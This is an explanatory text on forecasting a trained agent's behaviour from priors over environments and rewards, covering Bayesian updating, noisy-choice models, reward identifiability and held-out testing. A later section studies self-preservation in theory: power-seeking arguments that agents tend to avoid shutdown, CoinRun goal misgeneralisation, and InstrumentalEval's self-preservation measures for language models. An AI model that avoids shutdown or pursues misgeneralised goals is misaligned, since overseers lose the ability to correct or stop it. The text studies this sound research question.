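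Merging states carelessly can remove a real tendency from the forecast. If the observer combines *chocolate* and *hug* into one final state with a single reward drawn from a uniform distribution, the predicted probability that a very patient agent waits falls from ⅔ to ½, because the merged model omits the choice that made waiting attractive. Giving the merged state the higher of the two original rewards keeps the forecast at ⅔, but this works here only because the agent can always choose between the two.

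Merging can also make the forecast show a tendency that the agent doesn't have. Suppose waiting leads to one of two corridors, depending on the environment. One ends at *chocolate* and the other at *hug*, and the agent can't cross between them. An informed agent compares the candy with a single reward and waits with probability ½. If the observer merges the corridors and keeps both exits, the model includes a choice that no real agent has, and the forecast probability of waiting rises to ⅔. Giving each exit a 50% chance of working would be no better. If the agent could try again after a failure, the model would repeat the mistake about the locked door.

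Merging states simplifies the observer's calculation, whereas the encoding describes how the agent represents its situation. The observer can therefore test a merger by splitting the states again in a small part of the environment and checking whether the forecast changes. States are most worth keeping separate when the agent can reach different final states from them.

### Checking the solver

The most direct check is to compare the approximate method with exact answers on smaller versions of the same environments. A generator that makes buildings with forty rooms can usually make some with six. The observer should compare the two methods draw by draw, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the small-building average but may not in larger buildings. For example, if the approximate solver wrongly changes 12 of 200 draws from waiting to candy and 2 from candy to waiting, it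 understates waiting by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. Small buildings have shorter paths, so this check provides little evidence about accuracy on plans that take many steps.

The observer can test for that by solving the same draws with twice the depth, or ten times as many simulations, and checking whether the forecast changes. If the probability of entering the control room is 2% at a depth of ten, 9% at twenty and 21% at forty, none of these numbers is a usable forecast for a patient agent. A stable result is encouraging but not conclusive. In the environment with one reward at the end of a 30-step path, searches to depths 10 and 20 would agree with each other and both miss the reward.

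Changing the random seed while keeping the environments and reward functions fixed shows how much of the forecast comes from chance inside the solver. It doesn't reveal errors that the solver makes every time. For learned models, the observer has to repeat the training, because the same trained network is used for all the draws and any flaw in it affects them all. Suppose five networks, each tested on 10,000 fresh draws from the same kind of prior, give probabilities of waiting of 61%, 68%, 64%, 72% and 60%. The average is 65%, with a 95% interval, based on the five results, of plus or minus about 6 points. As with too few environments, more draws for each network would hardly narrow the interval.

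## Revising and testing the forecast against observed behaviour

Once the observer has watched the agent act, it can revise the joint prior with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the probability of each candidate by the probability that the candidate gave to what happened. If the prior takes the form of a sample of pairs, only their weights change. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives at s′. The weight of pair i becomes

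wᵢ ← wᵢ · Pr(a | s, Mᵢ, Rᵢ) · Tᵢ(s′ | s, a),

where Tᵢ gives the transition probabilities in environment Mᵢ. The first factor is the probability of the choice and the second is the probability of its result. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a rule of this kind. It lists every combination of a goal and an initial state, multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the observed action, and simulates the next state. It assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, so its agent is informed.

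### What one choice reveals

Suppose the observer has drawn 1,200 pairs for the waiting game with the dead end, half of them open and half closed, and sees a very patient, informed agent go to *wait*. The agent would do this under about 400 of the open pairs and 300 of the closed ones, so the observer gives the other 500 weight 0. The probability that waiting opens the choice between *chocolate* and *hug* rises from ½ to 400/700, or 4/7.

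An uninformed agent that gives the two environments even odds waits with probability 7/12 in both, because its choice can depend only on its rewards and beliefs. Seeing it wait therefore leaves the observer's probability at ½. If the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be informed or uninformed, seeing it wait raises that probability to 15/28, about 54%.

Rewards and environment were independent under the prior, but not after an informed agent has waited. The agent must like chocolate or a hug at least as much as candy if the environment is open, and the dead end at least as much as candy if it is closed. The table gives the probability that the agent likes candy better than both chocolate and a hug, which was ⅓ before the observation.

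| Agent that waited | If open | If closed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 1/6 | 1/14 |
| Uninformed, with even odds | 1/14 | 1/14 | 1/14 |

If the observer later learns that the agent likes candy best of the three, an informed agent's environment must be closed, but the observer learns nothing about an uninformed agent's environment. The observer therefore has to keep weights on pairs of environments and reward functions, since separate weights on each would lose this connection.

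The revised weights also give a forecast for the same agent's next game. If the agent is informed and the game is open, the probability that it waits rises from ⅔ before the observation to 13/14 after it.

A single choice is weak evidence about the environment. Watching the same optimal agent repeat that choice adds no evidence, but watching other agents with independent rewards can. If the environment is open, it takes about fifty informed agents, on average, to raise the probability we assign to its being open from ½ to 95%.

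The update compares only the candidates the observer has described. The earlier prior was 0.5 for the open game, 0.4 for the closed game and 0.1 for anything else. If the observer then sees an informed agent wait, the probability of the open game is only known to be between 52.6% and 62.5%, because the observer has not specified how likely waiting is under "anything else".

### Allowing for mistakes

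A single slip by the agent would give the true pair a weight of 0, and no later evidence could restore it. Observers therefore usually assume a noisy-choice model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse two of them. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a with probability

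exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions a′. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal agent.

Noise in an agent's choices weakens the evidence they give about its environment. When an agent's reward is 0.6 for candy and 0.9 for chocolate, its options differ by 0.3 in long-run reward per step, and it waits with probability 95% at β = 10 and 57% at β = 1. If all rewards are independent and uniform, seeing an informed agent wait raises the probability of the open environment to 57.1% for an optimal agent, 56.7% at β = 10, and only 51.9% at β = 1.

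The other model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. The value of a state is then (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a)), which increases with the number of actions even if they are all equally good. The model can therefore predict a preference for keeping options open that the agent doesn't have. Suppose every reward in the original waiting game is 0, β is 1, and only *start* and *wait* offer more than one action. As γ approaches 1, the model predicts that the agent waits with probability ⅔. If every state offers two actions, including the resting places, where they do nothing, the probability falls to ½. An observer who uses this model should check that a predicted tendency doesn't come from the number of actions.

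### What behaviour cannot identify

Even with unlimited observations, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues describe a data source's ambiguity as the set of changes to the reward function that leave the data the same. One such change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, for any function Φ. Along a path, these additions cancel except for the term at the start, so they cannot affect the agent's choices. Observing an optimal policy leaves the ambiguity from potential shaping and more, while observing a noisy agent leaves less than that because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much it values one action over another.

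When rewards depend only on the state, some of this freedom may disappear. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a noisy agent's behaviour determines such rewards up to a constant exactly when every shaping that keeps them dependent only on the state comes from a constant Φ. The original waiting game doesn't meet this condition, because it has five rewards but only two numbers describe the agent's behaviour, its odds of waiting at *start* and its odds of choosing chocolate at *wait*. At γ = 0.9, raising the reward of *wait* by 1 and that of *candy* by 0.1 changes neither of these odds.

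The noise level creates another ambiguity. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, notes that a rescaled reward can be indistinguishable from the original if the noise is rescaled too. In the Boltzmann model, doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour.

A reward function can fit observed behaviour perfectly and still forecast badly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. Under the maximum-entropy model with β = 1, this reward reproduces any behaviour exactly. But it also gives every state a value of 0 whatever the transitions are, so the model forecasts that the agent will keep choosing as before when the environment changes.

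Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, a reward function that fits all the data from one environment can imply any expected rewards at all for actions whose transition probabilities differ in another. This isn't true of rewards that depend only on the state, which is a good reason to use them if the observer can defend that choice.

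The agent's beliefs add to the problem, because agents with different beliefs and rewards can make the same choices. For example, two uninformed and very patient agents are in the waiting game with the dead end. Each has a reward of 0.6 for candy, 0.2 for the dead end and 0 for a hug. Agent A has a reward of 0.7 for chocolate and believes the environment is open with probability 0.9. Agent B has a reward of 1 for chocolate and believes the environment is open with probability 9/16. Waiting is worth 0.65 to both, so they make the same first choice, and make it equally often if their choices are noisy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies ambiguity in both the agent's model of the world and its reward, and derives guarantees for particular changes of environment.

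### Estimating goals and dynamics together

Inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behaviour, usually takes the environment as given. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) set out to jointly estimate the agent's reward function, the true transition probabilities and the transition probabilities the agent believes in. They look for the values that make the observed choices and transitions most probable. The choices can reveal something about transitions that nobody has seen. For example, if an agent takes a long road around a forest, the forest may be hard to cross.

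One test of estimating rewards and transitions jointly used a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in the forest. The simulated agent preferred roads and had a goal to reach. The joint method predicted new demonstrations better than two methods that estimated the transitions separately, and it needed many fewer demonstrations. It also did better when the experimenters transferred the estimated rewards and transitions to a second satellite image.

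The test favoured the method because the agent chose according to the noise model that the method assumed, and the experimenters assumed that the agent's beliefs about the transitions were correct. The results support joint estimation for an agent that knows the transitions, but they do not show whether joint estimation can separate an agent's goals from its mistaken beliefs.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer people's mistaken beliefs about what their actions do from tasks with known rewards. One task is not enough, because if a person is steering towards a target, anything they do can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to it. In simulations, the estimates became more accurate with more tasks. Estimating rewards and beliefs together, using a variant of Herman and colleagues' method, did better than chance but much worse than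 first learning the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

Reddy and colleagues also asked twelve people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the estimated beliefs described a slower game than the real one. The experimenters then used these beliefs to infer where a player was trying to go and corrected the controls to match. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. This is indirect evidence that the estimates were right, since nobody can observe a player's true beliefs. The models of continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, so the method may need stronger assumptions in a complicated environment.

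Another way to limit the ambiguity is to put a prior on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that without this prior, a forecaster can't tell a high reward from an overly optimistic belief about reaching it. The prior gives more weight to beliefs that predict the observed transitions well, and a parameter λ controls how much more.

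Suppose five agents have waited and all found the choice open. If q is the probability that the next agent assigns to the open environment, the prior density of q is proportional to q^(5λ). The mean of q is ½ at λ = 0, where experience has no effect, 0.86 at λ = 1 and 0.98 at λ = 10. By varying λ, the observer can therefore model agents ranging from one that may believe anything to one that is almost informed. The choice data may not determine λ, so the observer should report forecasts for several values.

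Wei and colleagues show that when λ is large, their method plans for the worst-case dynamics outside the observed data. This makes an imitating robot more robust, but it can mislead a forecaster because the actual agent may be less cautious. They also prove a bound on the difference in performance between the original agent and its imitation. The part due to errors in the choice model grows with 1/(1−γ), and the part due to errors in the dynamics grows with 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

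### Observations that separate the explanations

Agents A and B make the same first choice, but an observer who can change the game can tell them apart.

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | waits | waits |
| Better candy, worth 0.8 | takes candy | takes candy |
| Candy worth 0.8, and a trusted sign showing that the environment is open | takes candy | waits |
| Candy worth 0.7 and a better dead end, worth 0.5 | takes candy | waits |

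Changing only the candy measures the total value of waiting, which is the same for both agents. The sign removes their uncertainty, so their next choice depends only on their rewards. Improving the dead end distinguishes the agents without a sign, because B thinks it is more likely to end up there. Both tests need a common scale of reward, and the sign works only if the agent believes it.

Sometimes a forecaster already knows either the agent's rewards or how its environment works. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. Given that goal and some restrictions on the form of their beliefs, an observer can infer from where they serve how they think each direction affects their chances. The same work also reports a proof that observing an agent in two environments with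 known and sufficiently different transition laws can determine its rewards up to a constant. An observer would therefore do better to watch an agent briefly in several environments than for a long time in one, as long as the environments differ in the transitions that matter.

An observer who can set the agent's goal can test the agent's beliefs directly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reliably pursue many goals, its policy determines an approximate model of the environment's transitions. The paper's algorithm recovers this model by giving the agent either-or goals and recording which half the agent tries to achieve. In the hallway example, the goal might be to either open the door on the first try or roll at most n on a ten-sided die. If the agent tries the door when n is 4 and picks the die when n is 6, it puts the chance of the door opening on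 the first try between 40% and 60%.

Because few agents are equally reliable at every goal, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) constructs sets of goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition. Good performance on such a set is evidence that the agent has an accurate model of that transition, even if it is wrong about others. An observer worried about an off switch could test the agent's knowledge of that switch without mapping everything the agent believes.

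### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones to future work. A trained agent can differ from an optimal one in its competence and in what it pursues. Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the second difference is easy to overlook. As *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* summarises the argument, reward modifies a network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. The observer should therefore replace the optimal policy in each formula with a probability distribution over the policies that training might produce. Averaging over that distribution gives the forecast:

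Pr(sₜ = x) = Σ p(M, θ) · Pr(π | θ) · Pr(sₜ = x | M, π).

Here θ is the training set-up, including the reward signal, and the sum runs over environments M, set-ups θ and trained policies π.

Turner and Tadepalli show that counting arguments can survive this change. A training process is n-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if there are n ways of permuting its parameters that meet these conditions:

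- Each turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The resulting settings are all allowed.
- Different permutations never produce the same setting.

Every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

Whether a process meets these conditions depends partly on how capable it is. Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items from many rooms, with a separate reward for each kind of item. The learning algorithm DQN can't learn to leave the first room under any of these rewards, so permuting them can't make it leave. A better algorithm that explored three more rooms could collect a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. At least as many reward settings therefore lead it to leave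 as to stay, provided all the rewards are positive and different.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. The example shows that an optimal policy can be a poor model of a weak agent, and why a forecast based on one generation of agents may fail for the next, even if the environments and reward signals stay the same.

Training also narrows down the goals an agent might have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal. This is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule with a weight of 1 for reward functions in the set and 0 for all others. They assume that the agent learns a goal drawn uniformly from this set. They also assume that it then meets a new situation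 where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards between states gives another reward function in the set.

In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect a recurrent state's reward repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal and the discount rate is high enough, swapping the shutdown reward with that of a recurrent state makes shutdown suboptimal. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that if the discount rate is high enough for n recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the goals in the set. For a state where the agent can stay, the required discount rate is about 0.62 if the state is three steps away and 0.82 if it is ten steps away.

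The actual probability can be far above this bound. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which gives a single reward, or move to one state where it stays forever, with γ = 0.99. Staying is worth 100 times the reward of that state. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 99.5%, although the theorem's lower bound is only ½. But Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If both rewards are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the probability falls to ½, because staying in a state with a negative reward is usually worse than shutting down.

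The uniform draw is another weak point. Krakovna and Kramar cite CoinRun, a game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. This training was compatible with both wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An observer who had given the two goals equal probability would have given this outcome only a 50% chance.

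The argument also requires that training not influence the new rewards. If the agent values features that occur both in training and in the new situation, the exchanges may produce goals that training has already ruled out. The theorem therefore describes a default for agents that learn a goal and then face a very unfamiliar situation. It doesn't show how often training produces such agents, and Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

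### Experiments with trained agents

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, Bobrin and colleagues, Grigsby and colleagues, and Nikulski and colleagues varied both the goals and the environments of trained agents. They measured how well the agents adapted to new mazes, winds or combinations of rewards and transitions, but they didn't test probabilities that an observer had assigned to the agents' choices beforehand.

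*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains models to predict an agent's goal from its movements, then tests them on combinations of beliefs that did not occur in training, with both familiar and new agents. It compares four models. The first sees only the current trajectory, and the second also sees other behaviour by the same agent. The third receives extra training on the agents' desires and beliefs, and the fourth has to make its prediction through an explicit representation of both.

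The table shows how often the third and fourth models named the right goal when they had seen the full trajectory.

| Model | Familiar agents, new beliefs | New agents, new beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on desires and beliefs | 43.61% | 44.86% |
| Explicit representation of desires and beliefs | 51.87% | 55.90% |

The eight comparisons with new beliefs varied in how much of the trajectory the models saw. The fourth model was the best of the learned models in seven of them, and the third model was ahead by 0.21 percentage points in the other. Part of the improvement over the second model came from the extra training rather than the explicit representation. These results suggest that a predictor benefits from treating goals and beliefs as separate unknowns. Still, the best model was wrong about the goal in more than four cases out of ten, even after seeing everything the agent did.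 The test covered only inference on unseen cases, which is one part of forecasting where an agent will go.

Language models need a different kind of test because nobody can list their states and rewards. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests successive checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3 on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark with six kinds of task based on drives such as self-preservation. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem.) Other language models score each response from 0 to 1, and the share of responses scoring above 0.5 is the model's instrumental rate. The paper notes that instrumental behaviour doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts. An observer could still test forecasts against this rate by predicting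 it for each checkpoint before measuring it.

### Scoring a forecast on new environments

A fair test needs environments that played no part in building the forecast. It could proceed as follows:

1. Generate environments and set some aside. Hold out whole environments, since new episodes in a familiar building would test much less.
2. Fix the prior, the assumption about what the agent knows, the choice model and the event of interest. Record a probability for every held-out environment.
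3. Train agents with a range of reward signals and several random seeds, run them in the held-out environments, and record what they do.
4. Score the forecast and a simple baseline on the same outcomes.

One suitable score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. On average, a forecaster scores best by reporting its true probabilities. Herman and colleagues used this kind of score when they measured the average log likelihood of demonstrations on their second satellite image. The score is minus infinity if something happens that the forecast gave probability 0, which is another reason to allow for mistakes and for environments missing from the prior. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), penalises such errors less severely.

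One baseline is the frequency of the event in the training environments, used as the forecast for every new environment. A forecast that can't beat it gives no evidence that the forecaster understands how the environment affects the agent. A second baseline assumes that the agent will pursue the objective its designers stated. This may be much harder to beat for agents trained on a clear task.

The required test size depends on how much the forecasts vary between environments. Suppose half the held-out environments are open waiting games and half are closed, with one very patient, informed agent in each. The forecast probability of waiting is ⅔ in open games and ½ in closed ones, while the baseline probability is 7/12 in both. In the nine-against-one example, the forecast probability of action a is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the environment, and the baseline is ½. The table assumes that the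 forecasts are exactly right and uses natural logarithms.

| Test | Average gain over the baseline | Environments for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting game with the dead end | 0.014 | about 1,080 |
| Nine against one | 0.37 | about 25 |

A correct forecast for the waiting game would therefore look no better than the baseline in most small experiments. The observer should choose environments in which the forecast differs sharply from the baseline, and should calculate how many environments are needed before training any agents. As in sampling, the standard error must be calculated from the differences between environments, even if several agents act in each.

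To find out which assumption caused a poor score, the experimenter can score the forecast again with some of the unknowns filled in. If using the true environments greatly improves the forecast, the prior over environments was wrong. If the forecast is still poor with both the true environments and the rewards that the agents received in training, the agents may not know their environments, may choose badly, or may be pursuing something other than those rewards. Telling half of the agents which environment they are in would test the first explanation.
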